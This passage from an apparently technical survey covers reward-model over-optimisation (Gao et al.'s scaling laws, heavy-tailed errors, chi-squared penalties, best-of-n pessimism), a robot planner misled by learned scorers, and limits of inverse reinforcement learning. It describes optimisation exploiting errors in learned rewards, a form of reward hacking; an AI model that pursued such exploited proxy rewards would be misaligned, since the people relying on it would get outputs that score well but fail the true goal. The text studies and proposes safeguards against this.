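Measuring over-optimisation requires checking the true objective many thousands of times, which is expensive if people have to supply the answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and recorded the score that the large one gave the outputs, which they called the gold reward.

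They searched in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, which draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Its KL divergence from the reference is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 4.5 for $n=256$. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and fitted constants $a$ and $b$ that differ between the methods, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

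The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at $d=a/b$. The researchers chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold rewards. At a given distance from the reference, a KL penalty during reinforcement learning raised the learned reward but not the gold reward, so its effect was like that of stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference in KL than best-of-$n$ did for the same amount of optimisation, so equal KL doesn't mean equally hard search across methods.

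Simple noise can't explain the fall. If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, and both average zero, an option with learned reward $x$ has an expected true reward of

$$x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

This is smaller than $x$ but always increases with it. The true reward can fall only if the errors have a different distribution or depend on the option, as they do if the reward model is least accurate on unusual responses.

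*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues found no equally clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, each response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons and $\rho$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the true gain over the reference policy is at most

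$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2\rho M)\}}.$$

The square root comes from the KL term, $K$. For any quantity $f$, $\mathbb E_p[f]\le\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_0)+\log\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[e^f]$. Setting $f$ to $t$ times the difference between the reward and its mean, for any $t>0$, shows that the gain is at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$. This bound is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For the best of 256, the bound is 3.0 standard deviations. Picking the highest of 256 Gaussian rewards gains about 2.8 standard deviations on average.

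The part that depends on $M$ grows very slowly. If every response is relevant, the limit is 3.9 standard deviations with 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 with a million. A KL budget much larger than $\log(\rho M)$ therefore adds risk without raising the limit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each amount, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached with up to 8,192 candidates. With their smallest reward model, a line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a line in $M$ explained 57%. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so those data hardly distinguish between the two logarithmic forms. The preferences came from a model, and the researchers name a test with human preferences as a next step.

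### Rare, extreme errors

The derivation of the square root works because the average of $e^{tR}$ is finite for a Gaussian reward $R$. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are common enough to make this average infinite for every positive $t$. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, the normalising constant $Z$ is infinite too, so the KL-penalised problem has no optimum at any temperature.

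Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the reward's error has a heavy tail, some policies reach an average learned reward as high as we like with a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. Suppose the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ under the reference policy. A new policy copies the reference 99% of the time and otherwise picks outputs with errors above 1,000. Its average learned reward rises by roughly 10 or more, while its KL divergence is only about 0.08. If it instead picks outputs with errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 times, the reward rises by at least as much and the KL divergence drops to about 0.001. Neither version improves the true objective. With a light tail, such as a probability of $e^{-x}$, the first version would have a KL divergence of about 10.

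The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true objective without limit if the errors and the true objective are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true objective has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues then found that two open reward models gave approximately normal scores to text written by a chat model, which suggests light tails. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found only strings that the chat model would almost never write. Producing the best of them 1% of the time would give a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Huge rewards with almost no KL divergence were therefore not a practical danger for these models. But Kwa and colleagues think that the errors in real reward models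 are probably not independent of the true objective, so the reassuring theorem may not apply either.

### The chi-squared penalty

Capping the reward removes infinite errors, but a large error on a rare output can still mislead the search. Let $w(\tau)=p(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau)$ be the factor by which the search changes an option's probability. The *chi-squared divergence* is the average squared departure of this factor from one:

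$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[(w-1)^2\big].$$

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain why this is the relevant distance when the reward model learned from the reference policy's outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the reward error after the search is at most

$$\sqrt{\big(1+\chi^2(p\,\|\,\pi_0)\big)\;\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[\text{error}^2]}.$$

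Training can make the second factor small. The first factor limits how much worse the error can become when the policy changes, and KL divergence gives no comparable limit. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, and the search raises this to 10%. The KL divergence is about 1.1, while the chi-squared divergence is about 10,000. The chi-squared divergence is the better guide to the risk because the reward model may never have seen such an output.

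With a penalty of $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\chi^2$, the best weights are $w=\max\big(0,(\hat r-c)/\alpha\big)$, where $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. These weights grow linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the search can multiply an option's probability by at most about 11, compared with up to about 22,000 under the KL penalty.

The paper illustrates the difference with four options. For a sample size of 100, they are:

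| Option | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.005 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.005 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

The data happen to contain neither B nor C, so they can't show which of the two is good, and the reward model wrongly scores C above B. No method could identify B from these data, but a cautious one can still choose A almost always and get an expected true reward close to 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, the KL penalty puts 60% of the probability on C and gets 0.20, while the chi-squared penalty puts 3.5% on C and gets 0.48.

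The KL penalty would score 0.42 at a temperature of about 0.22, but Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which it does badly at every temperature. The chi-squared penalty needs a suitable temperature too, since below 0.0025 it puts all the probability on C. With a suitable temperature, Huang and colleagues' chi-squared method provably does nearly as well as any policy that the comparisons cover well. Comparable guarantees for methods with only a KL penalty require the comparisons to cover every policy that training might produce.

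Best-of-n has no temperature, so raising $n$ both adds good candidates and optimizes the reward model harder. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) bound its shortfall from a good policy by the sum of two terms, one shrinking like $1/n$ and the other growing like $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's responses. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the second term is about 0.1 at $n=100$ and 1 at $n=10{,}000$, leaving aside constant factors. They prove that the shortfall does grow this way in some problems.

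Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to its chi-squared weight. The temperature now controls how hard the method searches, so adding candidates can't push performance below a guaranteed level. The method's clearest benefit is protection against a poor reward model. In a test on school maths problems with 8,192 candidates and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered a small language model's accuracy by 5.6%, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and pessimism by 12.4%. The researchers used the best temperature for pessimism, and many of the differences across their tests were not statistically significant.

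### A robot planner with a learned scorer

A robot usually replans after every action, and each action changes the state from which the next plan starts. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured what happens to the true objective when such a planner searches harder to maximize a learned reward.

Their planner uses model predictive path integral control (MPPI). Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026), in *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, describe how it works:

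1. Add random noise to a plan to make many variants.
2. Simulate each variant and add up its reward.
3. Average the variants, weighting each by the exponential of its total reward divided by the temperature.
4. Carry out the first action of the average, then start again from the new state.

Bakshi and Bose's version uses 256 noisy variants of an original plan, each 20 steps long. The original plan comes from a *cloned policy*, which imitates recorded behaviour. The variants act as the prior, and the exponentiated score is the likelihood. At a very low temperature, the planner follows the single best-scoring variant, so it does best-of-n over plans.

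The *scorer* is a small neural network that gives each step a reward. The researchers trained it on pairs of recorded segments with the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, a person prefers segment A to segment B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)})$, where $R$ is a segment's total reward. They treated a tie as a probability of one half.

In the main tests, the planner simulates its variants in the same simulator the robot then acts in, so its predictions are exact and a wrong dynamics model can't explain a failure. The researchers also ran the planner with the true reward, which they call the perfect scorer. If return also falls with the perfect scorer, the planner itself is at fault, for example because it looks only 20 steps ahead.

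The labels came from three sources:

- For two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons agreed with the true ranking on 73% and 64% of pairs.
- For a simulated arm that opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window, a noisy program supplied up to 2,000 comparisons per task and agreed with the true ranking on 86–88% of pairs.
- The two authors also compared pairs of drawer and plate clips without knowing the true ranking. When they expressed a preference, they were right about 97% of the time.

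The arm's cloned policies imitated ten scripted demonstrations, so people supplied only comparisons.

### Gentle and hard search

The table gives average true returns. Gentle search has a temperature of 3 and hard search a temperature of 0.01.

| Planner | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
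| Equal weights (no search) | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, perfect scorer | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

In every column, hard search with a learned scorer did worse than both gentle search and the cloned policy alone. With human labels, it opened the drawer in 0 of 20 runs, while the cloned policy opened it in 10 of 10. With synthetic labels, it opened the drawer in 11 of 20 runs and moved the plate successfully in 15 of 20.

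The perfect scorer, which uses the true reward, shows that search could have helped on four of these five tests, all but Hopper. On Hopper, the perfect scorer's return fell from 575 under gentle search to 396 under hard search, because the robot often fell over beyond the planning horizon. The learned scorer's 356 is not clearly worse than 396, given standard errors of 39 and 26, so Hopper is weak evidence that the learned scorer caused the loss.

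Search with a learned scorer sometimes helped. On the window task, returns rose from 295 without search to between 375 and 392 with hard search, depending on the number of labels. With 2,000 synthetic labels, the drawer return rose from 899 under gentle search to 948 under hard search, but the plate return fell from 977 to 319. Human labels worked better on the plate task. With a scorer trained on 300 human labels, the return under hard search was 1,066, compared with 499 for synthetic labels on the same pairs, although with 500 human labels it was only 681.

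The effect also appeared under less artificial conditions. When the planner used a learned model of the dynamics, the return on the drawer task fell from 842 to 650 as search got harder, while planning with the perfect scorer still achieved 1,013. A scorer that used camera images predicted held-out labels about as well as the original, but hard search against it opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs.

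The researchers also tested best-of-n on single actions, a method some robot systems already use. The candidates were noisy copies of the cloned policy's action. With a scorer trained on 500 comparisons, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 candidates earned 530 on the drawer, less than the 755 earned by one noisy action chosen without selection. With 2,000 comparisons, selection beat one noisy action for every number of candidates tested.

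### How much of an apparent gain is real

Bakshi and Bose prove a limit on the damage that a scorer's errors can do at a single planning step. Let $J_i$ be the true return of variant $i$ out of $N$, $\hat J_i$ its learned return and $e_i=\hat J_i-J_i$ the error. Without search, each variant has probability $1/N$. With search it has probability $p_i$, so its weight is $w_i=Np_i$ and the weights average one. The apparent gain from searching is the change in average learned return, and the true gain is the change in average true return:

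$$\hat\Delta=\frac1N\sum_i(w_i-1)\hat J_i,\qquad \Delta=\frac1N\sum_i(w_i-1)J_i.$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves only the errors. Since the terms $w_i-1$ sum to zero, we can also subtract the average error $\bar e$ from every $e_i$ without changing the result:

$$\hat\Delta-\Delta=\frac1N\sum_i(w_i-1)(e_i-\bar e).$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$|\hat\Delta-\Delta|\;\le\;\underbrace{\sqrt{\tfrac1N\sum_i(w_i-1)^2}}_{s}\;\times\;\underbrace{\sqrt{\tfrac1N\sum_i(e_i-\bar e)^2}}_{\sigma_e}.$$

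So the true gain differs from the apparent gain by at most $s\sigma_e$, where $s$ is the distance moved (the square root of the chi-squared divergence) and $\sigma_e$ is the spread of the errors. An error that all the variants share does no harm, because it doesn't change how the planner ranks them. No smaller bound is possible without further assumptions, because the difference reaches this one when the scorer overrates each variant in proportion to its extra weight.

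If the planner picks the best of 256 variants, one weight is 256 and the rest are zero, so $s=\sqrt{255}$, or about 16. If the learned returns are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the winner scores about 2.8 above average. The bound guarantees a true gain only if 16 times the error spread is less than 2.8, which means an error spread below about 0.18. Averaging several of the best variants tolerates much larger errors:

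| Variants averaged | Distance moved | Apparent gain | Largest safe error spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 16.0 | 2.8 | 0.18 |
| Best 16 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 0.51 |
| Best 64 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.73 |
| Best 128 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Sampling more variants weakens the guarantee for the single best one. With 10,000 variants, the distance is 100 but the apparent gain is only about 3.9, so the error spread would have to be below 0.04 to guarantee any true gain.

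Given the error spread $\sigma_e$, a planner can maximise the guaranteed gain, $\hat\Delta-\sigma_e s$. Bakshi and Bose prove that the best weights are the chi-squared weights at the temperature where temperature times distance equals $\sigma_e$. If the errors vary as much as the learned returns do, no search can guarantee a gain, and the planner should weight all the variants equally.

These are worst-case limits, and errors are rarely arranged in the most harmful way. The researchers compared the two approaches at 2,042 states. With the true error spread, the cautious rule never lost. Hard search gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but at its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations of return. A robot that plans 150 times in an episode has many chances to reach such a state.

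The bound covers only the choice among variants, judged over the next 20 steps. On the plate task, the planner's choices were better by that measure, but the whole episodes went worse, so satisfying the bound at each step doesn't ensure a good episode.

### Why accurate labels gave no warning

The scorer trained on human drawer labels had the best held-out accuracy, 0.97, but led to the worst planning. The person had called 55 of the 300 pairs ties. When the researchers ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they kept only the pairs the person had decided, still ordered by true return, the drawer never opened. When they dropped 55 random pairs instead, it opened in 6 of 10 runs again. Planning depended on the close comparisons, which the person couldn't make. In a recorded failure, the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

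In theory, the true gain from gentle search is proportional to the correlation between learned and true returns across the planner's variants. Held-out accuracy did not predict this correlation. The drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88 but a correlation of only 0.07, so it was almost useless for choosing between the variants. A test on recorded behaviour contains many easy comparisons between good and bad attempts, whereas the planner has to choose between slight variations on one plan.

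As search got harder, true return followed curves like those Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n, with $d$ now measured between the planner's weights and equal weights. It rose and then fell for the walking robots, fell from the start on the drawer and plate tasks, and rose throughout on the window task. On the drawer task, the initial slope became positive at around 1,200 synthetic labels.

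### Remedies

The researchers tried several ways to make hard search safer. They replaced the exponential weights with *chi-squared weights*. They also built a *cautious ensemble*, training five scorers and subtracting the standard deviation of their scores from the average, which is similar to the ensemble method Filos and colleagues used for uncertain priors. Other versions combined chi-squared weights with the ensemble average, stopped the search with an automatic guard, or set the temperature automatically.

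| Remedy | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (hard search) | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Chi-squared weights | 364 | 303 | 480 | 211 | 448 |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Chi-squared on ensemble average | 485 | 448 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
| Automatic guard | 409 | 361 | 729 | 222 | 335 |
| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
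| Worst-case rule, uncalibrated | 460 | 569 | 575 | 231 | 699 |
| Worst-case rule, calibrated | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

The cautious ensemble worked well on the drawer with synthetic labels, probably because the planner was reaching unfamiliar states where the scorers disagreed. It helped little where the scorers made the same mistakes. Disagreement between scorers underestimated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

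Calibration estimates the error spread from a direct test. The researchers ordered each of 100 pairs of the planner's own variants by true return and counted how often the scorer gave the same order. If the orders match for a share $c$ of the pairs, the estimated correlation is $\sin(\pi(c-\tfrac12))$. A 90% match gives a correlation of 0.95 and an error spread of 0.31 times the spread of the scores. At 50%, the correlation is zero and the search stops.

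With calibration, the robot succeeded in all 50 runs of each of the three drawer and plate tests. On the human-label drawer test, it succeeded by not searching, and its return of 852 was the same as with equal weights. Calibration therefore kept a bad scorer from causing failures but did not make it useful, since the cloned policy alone earned a higher return in all three tests. Calibration also reduced the gain from search on the window task.

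A deployed robot can't rank plans by true return, so people would have to do it. When the author who had labelled the training data also ranked the calibration pairs, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, because a mistake shared by the person and the scorer looks like agreement. With the other author's rankings, the planner barely searched and the drawer opened in all 10 runs. Correcting for the many ties made the first author's rankings safe too.

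New labels on the planner's own behaviour helped most. The researchers trained a scorer on 250 comparisons, ran the planner, and collected 250 more comparisons of its behaviour. Hard search then earned 834 on the drawer, compared with 504 when all 500 labels were ordinary ones. Adding the cautious ensemble raised this to 975, above the cloned policy's 898. This fits the definition of over-optimisation as an error that a few well-placed judgments can correct.

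The evidence comes from simulated robots and small networks, and most settings had only ten runs. The two authors supplied the human labels for the arm.

### Rewards learned from demonstrations

All these rewards were learned from comparisons, not through inverse reinforcement learning. The bound applies to either kind because its proof doesn't depend on how the scorer was trained, but the size of the errors on the planner's own variants could differ quite a bit between the two.

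Maximum-entropy IRL includes something similar to the most successful remedy, because each update lowers the reward of features that the model predicts too often. If training finds a strange trajectory that the reward overrates, the next update corrects the error without a new label. Training corrects only the trajectories it explores, so a planner that later searches harder can still find other overrated ones.

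The effect of harder search also depends on the shape of the learned reward. Searching harder to maximize only CLAMP's Gaussian log-density leads back to the demonstrated mean, but a neural-network reward can have high peaks anywhere, even far from any demonstration.

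## When the model of the human is wrong

In Bakshi and Bose's drawer test, fresh comparisons of the planner's own behaviour repaired much of the damage from over-optimisation. But new data help only if the learner knows how people's behaviour reflects what they want. Suppose people believe that carrying a mug quickly spills tea 5% of the time, when the real figure is 20%. Carrying it slowly never spills tea but takes 10 seconds longer, and people choose each speed equally often. To them, a spill is as bad as losing 200 seconds, because 5% of 200 is 10. A robot that assumes they know the real risk concludes that a spill is only as bad as losing 50 seconds. More demonstrations of the same kind would only make it more confident in the wrong figure.

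### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Even a correct model of the person usually leaves several possible rewards. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described this problem for people who behave optimally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is always a possible solution, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

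A zero reward no longer fits if we assume that people choose better options more often, because it predicts random behaviour. Other ambiguities remain. One of them, *potential shaping*, gives each state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$ and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ says how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. Without discounting, the added terms cancel along a trajectory, except for the first and the last. For example, a robot might gain 5 points for lifting the mug and lose 5 for setting it down. Every delivery includes both steps, so the ranking of deliveries stays the same. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that shaping and multiplication by a positive number preserve the optimal policy. Any other change can alter it unless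 we know more about the environment.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for several kinds of data, these ambiguities remain even when the data is infinite. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly what remains unknown under three models of people: optimal behaviour, the Boltzmann-rational model, and the causal-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of the product of its value and the rationality coefficient.

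Under the two noisy models, rewards that predict the same behaviour can differ only by shaping and by *redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Neither changes how policies rank in the environment where people gave the demonstrations. The optimality model identifies only the best policies, so if a kettle blocks the best route, the demonstrations don't show which detour people would prefer. People's occasional second choices give a planner that information, if the model of their noise is right.

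### When the environment changes

Several changes to a reward that make no difference during the demonstrations can matter later:

| Change to the reward | Best plan stays the same if | Best plan can change if |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same number to every trajectory | Always | Never |
| Multiply by a positive number | The reward is the only term | The planner adds a term with its own scale, such as feasibility |
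| Potential shaping | The start, end and discount factor are fixed | The discount factor changes or plans can end in different states |
| Redistribution | The dynamics stay the same | The dynamics change |

Skalse and Abate illustrate the last row with a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it is equally likely to land directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. Its other moves slip in the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of the three rightward results and −1 for each leftward one. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each right-hand diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Both average 1 for trying to move right, −1 for left and 0 for up or down, so demonstrations on this floor can't distinguish them. On a dry floor, where every move goes straight, a robot that maximises the first reward goes right and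 one that maximises the second goes left.

Changing the discount factor can have a similar effect. Suppose a robot can go to its goal directly or through a middle state. If we add 90 to the reward for entering the middle state and subtract 100 from the reward for leaving it, the changes cancel at a discount factor of 0.90, since 0.90 × 100 = 90. At 0.91 they lower the value of the indirect route by 1, which can change the best plan.

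Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen after any change in the dynamics, however small. Some reward will fit the demonstrations perfectly but be as wrong as possible in the new environment. These are worst cases, though. In the discount example, a shift of 1 required changes of 90 and 100, and a learner that penalises large rewards would be less likely to choose changes that large. Villin and colleagues prove that, for rewards of limited size built from known features, the extra loss in a new environment shrinks as the parts of the reward that matter there come closer to the parts that the demonstrations revealed.

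Demonstrations under different dynamics can reduce ambiguity about the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) showed how to resolve this ambiguity for people whose choices follow an entropy-regularised model. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a later proof that sufficiently different dynamics can guarantee transfer even if the reward is not fully identified.

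### Separating people's aims from their mistakes

These results assume that we know how a person turns a reward into behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider the case where we have to infer this too. They use "planner" for the rule that turns a person's reward into a policy, but we will call it the person's planning rule to distinguish it from the robot's planner.

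Suppose somebody always carries tea slowly and never spills it. They may want to keep the tea in the mug and be good at doing so. They may not care whether it spills and carry it slowly out of habit. Or they may want to spill it but always choose the action that serves this aim worst. A robot that accepted this last explanation would spill the tea to help them. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every kitchen, so watching the person in more kitchens would not show which one is right.

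In general, any reward is compatible with any policy, because a person's planning rule could ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Even complete knowledge of the person's behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever policy the robot follows, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the largest loss any policy could have.

An obvious reply is to prefer simple explanations, which usually rescues learning from problems of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planning rule and the reward. They argue that a preference for simplicity doesn't help here:

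1. Applying a planning rule to a reward gives the policy. A program for the pair can therefore be only slightly shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
2. A few extra lines turn a program for the policy into an absurd pair. One such pair combines a reward of zero with the rule "always follow this policy". Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a rule that takes the highest immediate reward.
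3. These absurd pairs are therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be.
4. Reversing both the reward and the rule also takes only a few lines. The opposite of the sensible explanation is therefore about as simple as the sensible one.
5. A sensible explanation must also specify which behaviour is mistaken and by how much, so it is probably longer than the absurd ones.

The first four steps hold in programming languages that can express these operations briefly. The fifth is a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to specify how large this effect is and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, which suggests that behaviour alone doesn't determine it.

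Like the second absurd pair in step 2, a demonstration prior rewards whatever people usually do, so the planner cannot distinguish a common mistake from a correct action.

### Assumptions that can help

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People routinely judge one another's aims and mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't derive from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly.

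One such assumption is that people usually come close to achieving their aims. This rules out the explanation that someone who never spills tea is trying to spill it. We could also use tasks in which we already know the reward. If an experimenter pays people for every mug they deliver without a spill, we can learn about their planning rule from any departure from the best policy. We can then use that rule to interpret behavior in tasks where we don't know the reward.

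We could also ask people what they want, but their answers are behaviour too. A person who always chooses the worse option might also name the worse option when asked. Answers help if we assume that people usually say what they prefer. This is more plausible than assuming that all their movements are close to optimal, but it is still only approximately true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change people's answers about their values.

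### Learning the bias from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested the first two assumptions with simulated people. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A learner that attributes this to a preference for short-term pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys working through the night.

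The researchers simulated six kinds of planner on random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares. One was optimal and one planned only a few steps ahead. Two gave too much weight to immediate rewards, but only the "sophisticated" one took into account that it would still have this bias later. Of the last two, one overestimated and the other underestimated the chance that a move would have its most likely result. The researchers also made a version of each planner with noisy choices, for 12 demonstrators in all.

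A neural network learned each demonstrator's planning rule from 8,000 demonstrations. In one version, the network learned the rule from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. In another, no rewards were known, but the network first learned to imitate simulated optimal planners and then adjusted its planning rule and the rewards together. The table shows how much of the maximum true reward a robot earned by planning with the inferred rewards, in per cent:

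| Method | All 12 | Optimal | Optimal with noise | Naive about temptation, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal behaviour | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 | 52.8 |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 | 77.3 |
| Learn from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 98.5 |
| Learn, starting from optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 | 75.8 |
| Learn with no starting assumption | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
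| Exact planning with a fixed model | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

Learning the planning rule worked better on average than assuming a fixed one, but only when the researchers supplied known rewards or started the network from optimal behaviour. Without either, the robot earned almost no reward, even though this version predicted demonstrators' actions best. On new grids it predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the version that started from optimal behaviour. We would expect this result from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, and it means that accuracy at predicting behaviour is poor evidence that a learned reward is right.

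The last row of the table shows a drawback of using a neural network, which plans only approximately. For the optimal demonstrator, it lost about 11 percentage points compared with an exact calculation. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Their conclusion holds when the fixed model is nearly right, but over all 12 demonstrators the exact method did worse than both successful learning methods, because it failed badly with some of the noisy demonstrators. The study used no human data, and it assumed that each demonstrator had the same bias in every task.

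### Biases that no reward explains

A learner can sometimes treat a person's bias as part of their reward and still predict their behaviour well. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where this fails. The paper simulates a driver who knows the value of reaching the goal and the penalty for hitting things, but tends not to notice ice. On ice, the car slips sideways with probability 0.4.

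The researchers took 100 of this driver's trajectories and fitted an inverse reinforcement learning model that assumed full attention. The model's free parameters were the amount of noise, the discount factor and a bonus for driving on ice between traffic cones. Even the best fit was noisier than the driver and sometimes missed the goal. The driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the fitted model crossed the first and largely avoided the second. A planner that used the fitted reward would also treat some ice as desirable.

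Banerjee and colleagues knew the true reward, so they could estimate attention instead. In a simple grid world, they recovered biases about ice and cones well but had more trouble with parked cars. Hitting a parked car is penalised so heavily that the simulated drivers usually attended to one whatever their bias, so their behaviour gave little evidence of that bias. The method also recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes, using about 12 minutes of driving from each. It hasn't yet been tried on people's own driving, and it doesn't infer the reward and the bias together.

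### Which mistakes the learner can tolerate

No model of people will be exactly right, so we need to know which errors matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. Their longer paper gives the exact conditions. If the learned reward has to rank all policies correctly, the two noisy models tolerate only an error in the rationality coefficient (or the equivalent weight on entropy), and the optimality model tolerates no error.

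The conditions are looser if the learned reward only has to give the right optimal policy. The Boltzmann-rational model then works whenever people's most common action in every state is the best one, however they distribute their other choices. A driver who usually overlooks ice doesn't meet this condition. Meeting it may not be enough for a planner with constraints, because the best route may be blocked, and the planner then needs a correct ranking of the other routes.

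Skalse and Abate measure errors in the learned reward on a scale from 0, when it ranks policies the same way as the true reward, to 1, when it ranks them in the opposite order. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the dynamics or about how much people discount the future, the worst-case error is at least 0.5. Small errors in the observed policy can cause an error close to 1, but the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between their options. If somebody chooses A over B 50.1% of the time, a small sampling error can reverse the inferred preference. This matters less for the planner considered here, because such a weak preference has hardly any influence compared with the feasibility term.

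### The scale of the learned reward

An error in the rationality coefficient is harmless if the planner's objective is only the reward, but it matters if the objective also includes a feasibility term.

Let $\beta$ be the true coefficient and $\hat\beta$ the one the learner assumes. Under the noisy models, behaviour depends on the reward only through the product $\beta R$. The learner therefore finds a reward $\hat R$ with $\hat\beta\hat R=\beta R$, or

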